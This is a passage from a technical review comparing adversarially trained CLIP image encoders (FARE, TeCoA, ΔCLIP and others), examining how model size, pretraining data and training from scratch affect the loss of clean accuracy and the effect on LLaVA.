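| ImageNet-V2 | −0.7 | 2.5 | −3.2 | −6.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 7.7 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 9.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
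| ObjectNet | 21.3 | 15.5 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 38.3 | 30.2 | 8.1 | 12.3 |

FARE has no ordinary forgetting, and Schlarmann and colleagues trained it and the label-based method with the same settings, so the difference between the two gives a rough estimate of what fine-tuning on labels adds. On all six datasets, this difference has the same sign as the effect of ordinary fine-tuning.

By these two estimates, ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 8 to 12 of the 38 points that TeCoA² lost on ImageNet-A, or between a fifth and a third. On ObjectNet, it accounts for about a quarter of the loss by both estimates. On ImageNet-R, it could explain most or all of the loss. Its share seems to shrink at a larger perturbation budget, since TeCoA⁴ lost 51.0 points on ImageNet-A, only 3.9 more than FARE⁴.

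These estimates are rough, because the effects of labels and attacks need not add up, and the ordinary fine-tuning used larger images and also trained the final layer. The accuracy it loses also depends heavily on the settings. With ViT-B/16, Wortsman and colleagues found two learning rates that gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other but differed by as much as 8 points on shifted images. Schlarmann and colleagues chose their learning rate to protect zero-shot accuracy, so ordinary fine-tuning with their settings might well lose less than 12.3 points on ImageNet-A.

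The part of the loss due to ordinary fine-tuning is probably the easiest to recover. WiSE-FT, a method from Wortsman and colleagues, averages the weights of the fine-tuned and original encoders. With equal shares of each, it raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 65.4% to 79.9%, higher than the original CLIP's, and on ImageNet from 86.2% to 86.8%. Averaging an adversarially robust encoder with the original is less attractive because it can reduce adversarial robustness.

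Defences that leave the weights unchanged can avoid a large loss on ImageNet-A. In *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025), the test-time defence TTC lowered clean accuracy from 62.1% to 51.7% on ImageNet, but only from 30.3% to 29.6% on ImageNet-A. However, this CLIP encoder had much less accuracy to lose on ImageNet-A.

Wang and colleagues compared the robust encoders only with CLIP models that had not been fine-tuned with the TeCoA loss. They lacked a control for the fine-tuning itself, which would be a ViT-L/14 fine-tuned on unmodified ImageNet images with the same loss and the settings of Schlarmann and colleagues. Training this control would take roughly a tenth of the compute that TeCoA² needed, because it would skip the ten PGD steps per image.

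## FARE on larger encoders: does size reduce the loss?

If robustness requires extra capacity, as Mądry and colleagues found with small networks, a larger CLIP encoder should lose less clean accuracy. The loss does shrink with size up to ViT-L/14, though mainly on pictures of everyday objects. Two even larger encoders do not continue the trend, but they had much less adversarial training.

The letters in the encoders' names stand for base, large, huge and giant, and the number is the width of each image patch in pixels.

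| Image encoder | Weights (approximate) | Patches per 224 × 224 image | Pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 90 million | 49 | OpenAI, 400 million pairs |
| ViT-B/16 | 90 million | 196 | OpenAI, 400 million pairs |
| ViT-L/14 | 300 million | 256 | OpenAI, 400 million pairs |
| ViT-H/14 | 630 million | 256 | LAION-2B, 2 billion pairs |
| ViT-g/14 | 1 billion | 256 | LAION-2B, 2 billion pairs |

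ViT-L/14 has more weights than ViT-B/32 and also divides the image into smaller patches, so any benefit from using it could come from either difference.

### From ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14

The best-controlled comparison comes from Schlarmann and colleagues, who trained FARE⁴ on both encoders with the same data, attack and learning rate.

| Encoder | Test data | Original, clean | FARE⁴, clean | Clean accuracy loss (points) | Share of original accuracy lost |
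|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 62.2% | 51.1% | 11.1 | 18% |
| ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 74.9% | 70.4% | 4.5 | 6% |
| ViT-B/32 | 13 zero-shot datasets | 64.1% | 48.6% | 15.5 | 24% |
| ViT-L/14 | 13 zero-shot datasets | 73.1% | 61.1% | 12.0 | 16% |

The larger encoder lost less accuracy by either measure and was also more robust. Its zero-shot robust accuracy at 4/255 was 32.4%, against 21.9% for ViT-B/32. The team had chosen the learning rate in trials on ViT-B/32, which if anything favours the smaller encoder. Size reduced the loss by 6.6 points on ImageNet, where FARE was trained, but by only 3.5 points on the zero-shot datasets.

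Nie and colleagues give clean accuracies for FARE and TeCoA on three encoders in their study of the test-time defence CSR. The averages for ViT-L/14 nearly match those of FARE⁴ and TeCoA⁴ in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, so the training budget was probably 4/255. The study's robust accuracies are not useful here, because they probably come from images made to fool undefended CLIP. The table gives the clean accuracy loss in points, and as a share of the original accuracy in brackets.

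| Datasets | FARE, B/32 | FARE, B/16 | FARE, L/14 | TeCoA, B/32 | TeCoA, B/16 | TeCoA, L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of general objects | 17.1 (22%) | 12.8 (16%) | 8.4 (10%) | 16.4 (21%) | 13.1 (16%) | 10.4 (12%) |
| 4 fine-grained | 19.2 (27%) | 16.5 (22%) | 20.3 (24%) | 36.7 (51%) | 37.2 (49%) | 38.6 (46%) |
| 2 of scenes and places | 15.6 (40%) | 14.3 (35%) | 12.6 (28%) | 21.6 (56%) | 18.8 (47%) | 18.8 (42%) |
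| 4 specialised | 8.2 (23%) | 11.2 (29%) | 14.1 (30%) | 10.8 (30%) | 14.1 (36%) | 16.2 (35%) |
| All 16 | 15.2 (25%) | 13.5 (21%) | 13.3 (19%) | 20.7 (34%) | 20.1 (32%) | 20.0 (29%) |

On general objects, FARE's accuracy loss halved between ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14. On the fine-grained datasets (pets, flowers, food and cars), it didn't shrink in percentage points. The robust encoder's accuracy rose from 52.6% to 63.9%, but the original CLIP's rose slightly more, from 71.8% to 84.2%. Someone who needs a robust encoder is therefore still better off with the larger one, even where the loss doesn't shrink.

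The loss grew on the specialised datasets, which cover aircraft, satellite images, textures and tissue samples. On EuroSAT and PCAM, robust encoders of any size often score close to chance, so a better original encoder has more accuracy to lose.

The absolute and relative losses can also move in opposite directions. With the larger encoder, TeCoA's fine-grained loss rose from 36.7 to 38.6 points but fell from 51% to 46% of the original accuracy, because the original accuracy was higher. A fall in relative loss alone is therefore weak evidence that size protects clean accuracy.

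The ViT-B/16 FARE encoder scored 70.7% on Stanford Cars, 5.5 points above the original CLIP. This is hard to believe, since it lost 9.6 to 37.8 points on the other three fine-grained datasets. Without Cars, its average fine-grained loss would be 23.9 points instead of 16.5. The encoder also lost 15.9 points on ImageNet, more than the ViT-B/32 version of FARE⁴ that Schlarmann and colleagues trained. The FARE columns therefore can't show whether smaller patches alone reduce the loss.

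### Differences between methods shrink

Dong and colleagues trained five methods at 1/255 on ViT-B/32 and on a ViT-L encoder. The averages cover ImageNet and 14 zero-shot datasets.

| Method | Clean, ViT-B/32 | Clean, ViT-L | Robust (AutoAttack), ViT-B/32 | Robust (AutoAttack), ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 52.6% | 66.4% | 37.6% | 38.4% |
| PMG-AFT | 57.4% | 67.1% | 38.1% | 38.9% |
| FARE | 59.7% | 67.7% | 37.2% | 39.6% |
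| AoS | 61.7% | 68.4% | 42.2% | 43.5% |
| Hierarchical method | 62.1% | 68.4% | 42.7% | 44.3% |

The gap in clean accuracy between the best and worst methods was 9.5 points on ViT-B/32 but only 2.0 points on ViT-L. TeCoA gained most from the larger encoder, and the methods that already preserved more of CLIP's accuracy gained least. So a new objective that looks valuable on ViT-B/32, where most groups test, may make little difference on the larger encoders that systems like LLaVA use.

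With ViT-B/32, the original CLIP averaged 64.9%, so TeCoA lost 12.3 points and FARE lost 5.2. The paper's comparison of architectures doesn't include the original CLIP with ViT-L/14, but other studies suggest it would score roughly 72% to 74% on these datasets. If so, TeCoA lost about 6 to 8 points on ViT-L and FARE about 4 to 6. The larger encoder would then have reduced TeCoA's loss by a third or more, but FARE's loss would have stayed roughly the same.

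That differs from the results at 4/255, where the larger encoder reduced FARE's zero-shot loss by 3.5 points. The smaller budget may be the reason, since FARE loses little accuracy at 1/255 and a larger encoder has little to recover. Training quality may matter too. Robust accuracy barely rose with size in these tests, and the ViT-L version of FARE kept only 39.6% at 1/255, while FARE² from Schlarmann and colleagues kept 43.1% at the larger budget of 2/255 on a similar set of datasets. Better training could probably have made the ViT-L encoders more robust, perhaps with a larger loss of clean accuracy.

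### ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14

Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied FARE at 2/255 to ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14 from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains CLIP models on public data. For ViT-L/14, they used the FARE² encoder that Schlarmann and colleagues released. The next table gives accuracy on ImageNet with the original text encoders. The attack uses the first two parts of AutoAttack.

| Image encoder | Original, clean | FARE², clean | Clean accuracy loss (points) | FARE², robust at 2/255 | Images used in fine-tuning |
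|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 76.4% | 74.7% | 1.7 | 47.6% | 2.6 million |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.2% | 76.8% | 0.4 | 48.4% | 1.3 million |
| ViT-g/14 | 77.8% | 73.8% | 4.0 | 41.8% | 0.6 million |

ViT-H/14 lost almost no clean accuracy, but ViT-g/14, the largest of the three, lost the most and was the least robust. One possible reason is that ViT-g/14 processed only a quarter as many images in training as ViT-L/14 (see the last column). To save compute, the team trained both new encoders for 10,000 steps instead of 20,000, and used batches of 64 images for ViT-g/14 instead of 128.

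Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that the small batches explain ViT-g/14's poor result. Stopping training early may also have contributed. Khodabandeh and colleagues saw clean accuracy collapse early in FARE training at large budgets, and if ViT-g/14 had a milder drop, its accuracy had little time to recover.

The difference between ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 is too small to tell us much about the effect of size. Three groups measured the same pair of ViT-L/14 encoders, the original and FARE², on ImageNet and found losses of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.7 points. That spread is almost as large as the 1.3-point difference between ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 here. The 0.8-point difference in robust accuracy could also easily be chance if the attacks covered 1,000 images, as they did in the team's zero-shot tests.

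ImageNet was also FARE's training data. The paper's appendix gives results on 13 zero-shot datasets for the robust image encoders paired with robust text encoders. The team had trained the text encoders to give a sentence nearly the same embedding after a one-character change.

| Image encoder | Original, clean | Robust pair, clean | Clean accuracy loss (points) | Share of original accuracy lost | Robust pair at 2/255 |
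|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 71.6% | 66.3% | 5.3 | 7% | 41.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.9% | 70.9% | 7.0 | 9% | 45.9% |
| ViT-g/14 | 76.9% | 69.0% | 7.9 | 10% | 41.7% |

On unseen datasets, the accuracy loss rose with encoder size by both measures. ViT-H/14 had the smallest loss on ImageNet, but on the unseen datasets it lost more than ViT-L/14. It still had the highest clean and robust accuracy of the three robust encoders, mainly because its original encoder was better.

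PCAM accounts for part of the increase. ViT-L/14's score on that dataset rose from 53.0% to 59.9% after training, while the scores of the two larger encoders fell towards chance. Without PCAM, the losses are about 6.3, 7.2 and 8.3 points, which still rise with encoder size, but less steeply.

The robust text encoders also complicate the comparison. Adding them lowered clean ImageNet accuracy by a further 2.1 points for ViT-L/14 and 1.8 for ViT-g/14, but not at all for ViT-H/14. Their effect on the zero-shot datasets was probably small, at least for ViT-L/14, whose loss without PCAM is within 0.2 points of what Schlarmann and colleagues measured with the original text encoder.

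Losses on individual datasets follow no common pattern.

| Dataset | ViT-L/14 loss (points) | ViT-H/14 loss (points) | ViT-g/14 loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 5.9 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Oxford Pets | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| DTD (textures) | 10.8 | 7.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| EuroSAT | 34.7 | 38.1 | 36.6 |

EuroSAT alone makes up between a third and a half of each encoder's total loss. Doubling or tripling the number of weights did not reduce the loss on its satellite images.

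Stanford Cars shows how much pretraining data can matter. Both encoders pretrained on LAION-2B start at about 92% on it, against 77.5% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, and under attack they keep 55.6% and 52.1%, against 27.8%. Size is unlikely to explain the gap, because ViT-g/14 is larger than ViT-H/14 but does no better. LAION-2B may contain more captioned photographs of cars than OpenAI's pretraining data, which would let an encoder tell car models apart by a wider margin.

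Even ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14 differ in pretraining as well as size. OpenCLIP pretrained the first on 32 billion examples, counting repeats, and the second on 12 billion. A fair test would take encoders of several sizes with the same pretraining and fine-tune each on the same number of attacked images. The obstacle is compute, which kept Abad Rocamora and colleagues from training a robust version of the still larger ViT-bigG/14 image encoder.

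### Size and data without adversarial training

Undefended encoders remain vulnerable to an attacker who can use their gradients, even with more weights and more pretraining data. In tests by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, the original ViT-L/14, ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14 all had 0.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 2/255 and at most 0.3% on each of the 13 other datasets. ViT-g/14 has more than three times the weights of ViT-L/14, and LAION-2B has about five times as many image-text pairs as OpenAI's dataset.

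Results were similar under a weaker attack. Nie and colleagues attacked undefended CLIP with ten PGD steps at 1/255, and ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 both kept 4.0% accuracy on general objects. Ordinary contrastive training includes no attacked images, so using more photographs doesn't directly train an encoder to be less sensitive to tiny coordinated changes.

Scale does help against cruder changes. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They used six types of attack, none of which relied on the models' weights or gradients or limited how visible the change could be. These were random perturbations, two kinds of geometric mask, manipulations with objects from COCO, noise and blur from ImageNet-C, and artistic renditions from ImageNet-R.

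They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model misclassifies after the change. Averaged over the six types, it fell with the number of training images n:

$$\text{attack success rate (\%)}=55.53-3.16\,\log_{10}n$$

Ten times as much data thus lowers the rate by about 3.2 points. Going from 400 million images to 2 billion would lower it by 2.2 points, from 28.3% to 26.1%. Ten times as many weights lowered the rate by 13.4 points. The models with more data also tended to be larger (correlation 0.59), so part of the apparent benefit of data may come from size.

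CLIP models followed the data trend less closely than the others, and most, especially ViT-B/32, did worse than the amount of training data would predict. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the low quality of image-text pairs collected from the web is the cause. DINOv2, a family of models trained without captions on a smaller, carefully selected set of images, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3% for its largest version. Still, for a given CLIP architecture, more training data almost always lowered the rate.

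## ΔCLIP: adversarial training from scratch on web data

Adversarial fine-tuning has to make an encoder robust without damaging what it learned in pretraining. Wang and colleagues avoided this constraint by training ΔCLIP, a ViT-H/14, adversarially from scratch. They used 5.76 billion image samples, more than 2,000 times as many as Schlarmann and colleagues used for FARE.

ΔCLIP encoders are far more robust than fine-tuned encoders. The claim that they lose little or no clean accuracy is based on a comparison with OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which is smaller and older. Compared with a non-robust encoder of the same size trained on the same images, ΔCLIP scores 7.0 points lower on ImageNet and 36.6 points lower on ImageNet-A.

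### The objective

The training images come from DataComp-1B, a public collection of over a billion image-caption pairs from the web. Web captions are often short or irrelevant, so Wang and colleagues mixed them in equal parts with captions an AI model had written for the same images. ΔCLIP's main loss, like AdvFLYP's, is CLIP's contrastive loss on attacked images, but its image encoder starts untrained instead of from OpenAI's trained weights.

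Adversarial training updates only the image encoder's weights. Wang and colleagues first trained the text encoder on clean data and then froze it, so each caption's embedding remains a fixed target for the image encoder while the attacks change.

They also added the captioning loss from CoCa, an earlier image-text model. A decoder predicts the caption one word at a time from the image features, and the loss is

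$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cap}}=-\sum_{m}\log p\,(w_m\mid w_1,\dots,w_{m-1},\,\text{image})$$

where w_m is the caption's m-th word. The contrastive loss requires only enough detail to tell a caption from the others in its batch. If a batch has a single picture of a car, the feature "car" is enough to match it with "a silver Honda Civic outside a bank". The captioning loss stays high until the features also support the words "Honda Civic". In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that it helped both clean accuracy and robustness.

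### Three stages

Most of the training uses small images and attacks with few steps, which reduces the compute required. The last column is a rough estimate of that compute, calculated as the number of image patches multiplied by the number of passes, with one pass for each PGD step and one for the weight update.

| Stage | Image width | Patches per image | PGD steps | Budget | Samples | Share of compute |
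|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 pixels | 64 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion | 52% |
| 2 | 224 pixels | 256 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million | 28% |
| 3 | 336 pixels | 576 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million | 20% |

By the same count, running every sample at 336 pixels with four PGD steps would have taken nearly nine times as much compute. With the attacks, training took about 3.5 times as much compute as an ordinary run on the same schedule. The run took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. The recipe builds on AdvXL, which *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) introduced for robust ImageNet classifiers.

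### Accuracy against OpenAI's CLIP

Wang and colleagues measured robust accuracy on 1,000 images per dataset, using two 100-step attacks from AutoAttack. The OpenAI ViT-L/14 in the table is the 336-pixel version, and its robust accuracy is 0% on every dataset. FARE⁴ is the 224-pixel ViT-L/14 from Schlarmann and colleagues.

| Dataset | OpenAI ViT-L/14, clean | FARE⁴, clean | ΔCLIP, clean | FARE⁴, robust at 4/255 | ΔCLIP, robust at 4/255 |
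|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 70.8% | 74.8% | 35.4% | 60.0% |
| Caltech-101 | 83.4% | 84.7% | 85.1% | 64.0% | 80.4% |
| Stanford Cars | 79.4% | 63.8% | 91.7% | 12.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 76.3% | 95.1% | 27.2% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.4% | 55.2% | 78.1% | 16.3% | 43.8% |
| DTD (textures) | 55.7% | 43.8% | 60.0% | 17.3% | 45.4% |
| EuroSAT | 61.4% | 18.2% | 37.8% | 11.1% | 5.0% |
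| FGVC Aircraft | 33.3% | 22.0% | 40.3% | 2.4% | 30.4% |
| Flowers | 78.2% | 58.0% | 77.0% | 12.2% | 66.8% |
| Oxford Pets | 93.6% | 87.1% | 92.1% | 50.8% | 78.6% |
| Average without ImageNet | 72.7% | 56.6% | 73.0% | 23.8% | 56.3% |

On average across the nine datasets other than ImageNet, ΔCLIP is about as accurate under attack as FARE⁴ is on unmodified images. On Stanford Cars, an attack at 4/255 lowers ΔCLIP's accuracy by only 3.7 points.

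EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, is the exception. ΔCLIP's clean accuracy there is double FARE⁴'s but 23.6 points below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Its robust accuracy is 5.0%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, and FARE⁴'s is 11.1%, close to chance.

On clean images, ΔCLIP is more accurate than OpenAI's CLIP on six of the nine datasets and slightly more accurate on average. The claim that adversarial training reduces clean accuracy little or not at all is based on this comparison. But ΔCLIP has about twice as many weights as OpenAI's encoder and was trained on different data. An encoder of that size trained on the same data without adversarial training would also score higher than OpenAI's.

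### A non-robust encoder of the same size

A closer counterpart to ΔCLIP is an earlier ViT-H/14 that was also trained on DataComp-1B and finished at 336 pixels, but without adversarial attacks. It comes from Li, Wang and Xie's *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* (2023), which introduced CLIPA, a way to train CLIP with less compute by using smaller images and shorter captions for most of the run. That paper and the ΔCLIP paper share two authors and report identical scores for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on all the datasets below, so differences in prompts are unlikely to affect the comparison.

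| Dataset | CLIPA-H/14, clean | ΔCLIP, clean | Clean accuracy loss (points) | Loss measured against OpenAI ViT-L/14 (points) | ΔCLIP, robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.8% | 74.8% | 7.0 | 1.8 | 60.0% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 75.6% | 66.7% | 8.9 | 4.2 | 49.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 94.4% | 91.3% | 3.1 | −2.2 | 81.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 72.8% | 68.3% | 4.5 | −7.3 | 57.4% |
| ObjectNet | 77.4% | 63.3% | 14.1 | 8.4 | 42.9% |
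| ImageNet-A | 82.7% | 46.1% | 36.6 | 31.4 | 21.6% |

ΔCLIP loses an average of 12.4 points on these six datasets when compared with CLIPA-H/14, about twice the 6.1 points it loses against OpenAI's encoder. On renditions and sketches, it scores higher than OpenAI's encoder but lower than CLIPA-H/14.

The loss does not appear in retrieval, where the model matches captions to pictures and pictures to captions. On COCO, ΔCLIP ranks the right picture first for 49.2% of captions, the same as CLIPA-H/14, and a right caption first for 68.4% of pictures, compared with 67.2% for CLIPA-H/14. On Flickr30k, the two are also within a point of each other. However, half of ΔCLIP's training captions were AI-written descriptions, which probably resemble the descriptive sentences in COCO and Flickr30k more than web captions do. This advantage could have offset a loss in retrieval accuracy from adversarial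 training.

For the other nine datasets, the pages of results that Li and colleagues published cover H/14 models trained on LAION-2B, not DataComp-1B.

Li and colleagues report seven of the scores below, all for a CLIPA-H/14. LAION's *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP* reports the scores for cars and aircraft, which are for an ordinary OpenCLIP ViT-H/14. The last column compares FARE⁴ with the 224-pixel CLIP it started from.

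| Dataset | Non-robust ViT-H/14 | ΔCLIP | ΔCLIP loss (points) | FARE⁴ loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 84.6% | 85.1% | −0.5 | −1.4 |
| Stanford Cars | 93.5% | 91.7% | 1.8 | 14.1 |
| Oxford Pets | 94.5% | 92.1% | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 42.8% | 40.3% | 2.5 | 9.6 |
| Flowers | 79.6% | 77.0% | 2.6 | 21.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.2% | 95.1% | 3.1 | 19.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.4% | 78.1% | 8.3 | 20.6 |
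| DTD (textures) | 71.4% | 60.0% | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| EuroSAT | 64.0% | 37.8% | 26.2 | 44.4 |

ΔCLIP loses an average of 6.4 points on these datasets, compared with 16.2 for FARE⁴. ΔCLIP's true loss may be somewhat higher, because DataComp-1B seems to be a better training set than LAION-2B. Li and colleagues' H/14 scored 2.7 points higher on ImageNet when trained on DataComp-1B.

ΔCLIP is far more robust than FARE⁴, yet its losses on cars, aircraft and flowers are small, and it tells car models apart almost as well as an ordinary encoder. Most of the fine detail that separates similar classes can therefore survive adversarial training if distinguishing the training images and captions requires it. This is evidence against the explanation that fine-tuned encoders do so badly on these classes because robustness itself removes that detail. On textures, however, both encoders lost about 11 points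 (DTD), perhaps because a texture consists of the kind of faint pattern that an attacker can alter.

ΔCLIP's EuroSAT result remains unexplained. Ordinary ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 encoders trained on web images score between 61% and 73% on EuroSAT, so the web evidently has enough satellite images to learn from. Unfamiliarity with such images is therefore a less convincing explanation for ΔCLIP than for FARE, although DataComp-1B could contain fewer satellite images than LAION-2B.

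### How unusual is the loss on ImageNet-A?

Among ordinary models, accuracy on ImageNet-A varies steeply with accuracy on ImageNet, so ΔCLIP's loss of 36.6 points on ImageNet-A may overstate any specific weakness. OpenCLIP's non-robust ViT-L/14 scores 72.8% on ImageNet and 46.5% on ImageNet-A, and its ViT-H/14 scores 78.0% and 59.2%. A straight line between them gives about 51% on ImageNet-A for a model with ΔCLIP's ImageNet accuracy. A line through two CLIPA models gives about 58%. ΔCLIP scores 46.1%, which is 5 to 12 points below these estimates.

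The corresponding shortfall for FARE⁴ is 18 to 24 points, even though it started from an OpenAI encoder that was unusually good at ImageNet-A. Most of ΔCLIP's loss on this dataset seems to come from its being a weaker model overall, whereas FARE⁴ also lost accuracy specifically on hard photographs. This fits Wang and colleagues' view that fine-tuning on ImageNet overfits to a narrow set of images.

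### Does the advantage come from training from scratch?

ΔCLIP differs from the fine-tuned encoders in size, resolution and data, as well as in when its adversarial training began. The FARE² version of ViT-H/14 that Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained helps separate these factors, because it has the same architecture as ΔCLIP and a web-scale pretraining set. On ImageNet, it reached 76.8% clean accuracy and 48.4% robust accuracy at 2/255, while ΔCLIP has 74.8% clean accuracy and 60.0% robust accuracy at 4/255. On Stanford Cars, the FARE² encoder's robust accuracy was 55.6% at 2/255, compared with 88.0% at 4/255 for ΔCLIP. Briefly fine-tuning a larger encoder with good pretraining data is evidently not enough to match ΔCLIP's robustness.

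ΔCLIP loses 7.0 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet, while ViT-H/14 lost only 0.4 points with FARE². Even the smaller ViT-L/14 lost less with FARE⁴, at 4.7 points. Adversarial pretraining gives much more robustness, and on many more kinds of image, but it has not reduced the loss of clean accuracy on ImageNet.

Training on more images did not remove the loss either. Extrapolating AdvFLYP's trend suggested that about 700 million image-caption pairs might restore CLIP's clean accuracy. ΔCLIP processed eight times that many samples and still has lower clean accuracy than its counterpart, though it trained at larger perturbation budgets than AdvFLYP's 1/255.

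### What still differs from CLIPA-H/14

CLIPA-H/14 is the closest published counterpart, but it is not a copy of ΔCLIP without the attacks.

| | ΔCLIP | CLIPA-H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | 5.12 billion samples at 112 pixels | 12.8 billion samples at 84 pixels |
| Later stages | 512 million at 224, 128 million at 336 | 512 million at 224, 128 million at 336 |
| Captions | Half web, half AI-written | Web |
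| Loss | Contrastive and captioning | Contrastive |
| Text encoder | Trained first, then frozen | Trained together with the image encoder |

CLIPA-H/14 saw more than twice as many samples as ΔCLIP. In CLIPA's experiments on LAION-2B, an H/14 reached 74.1% on ImageNet after 2.56 billion first-stage samples and 77.9% after 12.8 billion. If each doubling adds the same number of points, going from 5.12 to 12.8 billion would add about 2 points. This may overstate ΔCLIP's disadvantage, because its first-stage images were larger and it processed nearly as many image patches in total (roughly 530 billion, against 600 billion for CLIPA-H/14).

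The captioning loss has the opposite effect, since Wang and colleagues found that it raised clean accuracy. The effect of the AI-written captions on classification is harder to guess. Overall, adversarial training probably lowered ΔCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by around 5 points or more, though this estimate is quite uncertain. The remaining differences seem unlikely to explain the gaps of 14 points on ObjectNet or 37 on ImageNet-A.

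A matched experiment would repeat ΔCLIP's training without the attacks and keep everything else the same, including the captions, both losses, the frozen text encoder and the number of samples. By the estimate above, this would take a little over a quarter of ΔCLIP's compute, or about two days on the same pod. Wang and colleagues may already have a similar image encoder, because they trained the text encoder on clean data with the same schedule and contrastive training normally produces both, but they report no accuracy for one.

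Adversarially fine-tuning CLIPA-H/14 on DataComp-1B, at ΔCLIP's budgets, would show whether adversarial training has to start from scratch. Keeping ΔCLIP at 4/255 in the third stage would show how much of the accuracy loss comes from the final move to 8/255, which is twice the attack size used in the robustness tests above.

A test using weights that are already public would take less compute. Judging by its name, Hugging Face's *delta_clip_l14_224* page offers a ViT-L/14 version of ΔCLIP for 224-pixel images, although its description still refers to the H/14. Anyone could compare it with an ordinary ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B.

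### Robustly pretrained encoders inside LLaVA

Wang and colleagues also trained LLaVA with ΔCLIP as its image encoder, and the result again depends on the baseline. On TextVQA, which asks about text in pictures, this version scored 5.7 points higher than LLaVA with OpenAI's 224-pixel encoder. In a separate comparison with the 336-pixel encoder, it scored 1.0 point lower on TextVQA and slightly lower on the other six benchmarks, including 0.7 points lower on VQAv2, which asks general questions about images. FARE⁴ lost much more, falling 8.8 points short on VQAv2 and 19.0 on TextVQA.

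*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) independently tested LLaVA trained with two encoders, AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H, that were adversarially pretrained on web image-text pairs. Malik and colleagues describe both encoders as versions of AdvXL, so the results test the general approach and not necessarily ΔCLIP itself. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a study by some of ΔCLIP's developers, used a LLaVA built on ΔCLIP but repeated its published scores. Malik and colleagues' caption scores are averages over COCO and Flickr30k, measured under a strong sequence of attacks at 8/255.

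| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | TextVQA, clean | Captions, attacked | TextVQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 100.3 | 42.9% | 1.1 | 0.0% |
| FARE⁴ | 87.6 | 31.0% | 13.0 | 5.7% |
| AdvXL-H | 82.9 | 21.0% | 32.9 | 8.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 39.0% | 41.6 | 16.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 100.0 | 42.3% | 44.2 | 17.8% |

AdvXLCLIP-L is the fairest comparison because it is the same size as OpenAI's encoder. It lost 4.2 points on captions and 3.9 on TextVQA, about a third of what FARE⁴ lost, and was much more robust. AdvXLCLIP-H lost almost nothing, but it is larger than the encoder it was compared with, as ΔCLIP was.

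AdvXL-H went through the same kind of pretraining, followed by adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet labels. The fine-tuning seems to have done great damage. AdvXL-H has half the clean accuracy of AdvXLCLIP-H on TextVQA, a caption score 17 points lower, and less robustness. This agrees with evidence from TeCoA that training on a fixed list of classes discards information other tasks need, even when the encoder is already robust.

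These tests support adversarial pretraining as a way to build robust systems, but they provide little evidence about zero-shot classification. Malik and colleagues did not measure the clean zero-shot accuracy of the two AdvXLCLIP encoders, and training LLaVA around an encoder can compensate for some of the encoder's weaknesses. No later group appears to have adversarially trained another CLIP from scratch and published its clean zero-shot accuracy.

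Both teams also tried adversarial training of LLaVA as a whole. With ΔCLIP as the encoder, training at 8/255 raised VQAv2 accuracy under attacks of that size from 41.1% to 52.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 74.8% to 69.5%. Malik and colleagues found smaller changes with AdvXLCLIP-L. Averaged over four question-answering datasets, accuracy under attack rose from 25.9% to 30.2% and clean accuracy fell from 51.9% to 49.4%. With OpenAI's ordinary encoder, the same training failed in both studies. In Malik and colleagues' version, the clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and the system gained no robustness.

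## Standard image classifiers: the same tradeoff with ImageNet labels

ΔCLIP's remaining accuracy loss could mean that its training still has flaws, or that no classifier can become robust without losing some clean accuracy. Researchers debated this question for conventional classifiers before anyone had made CLIP robust. Those classifiers are tested on the same classes they were trained on, so unfamiliar classes cannot explain their lost accuracy.

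### A task where robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task on which every robust classifier must give up some clean accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has one strong feature and d weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,1)$$

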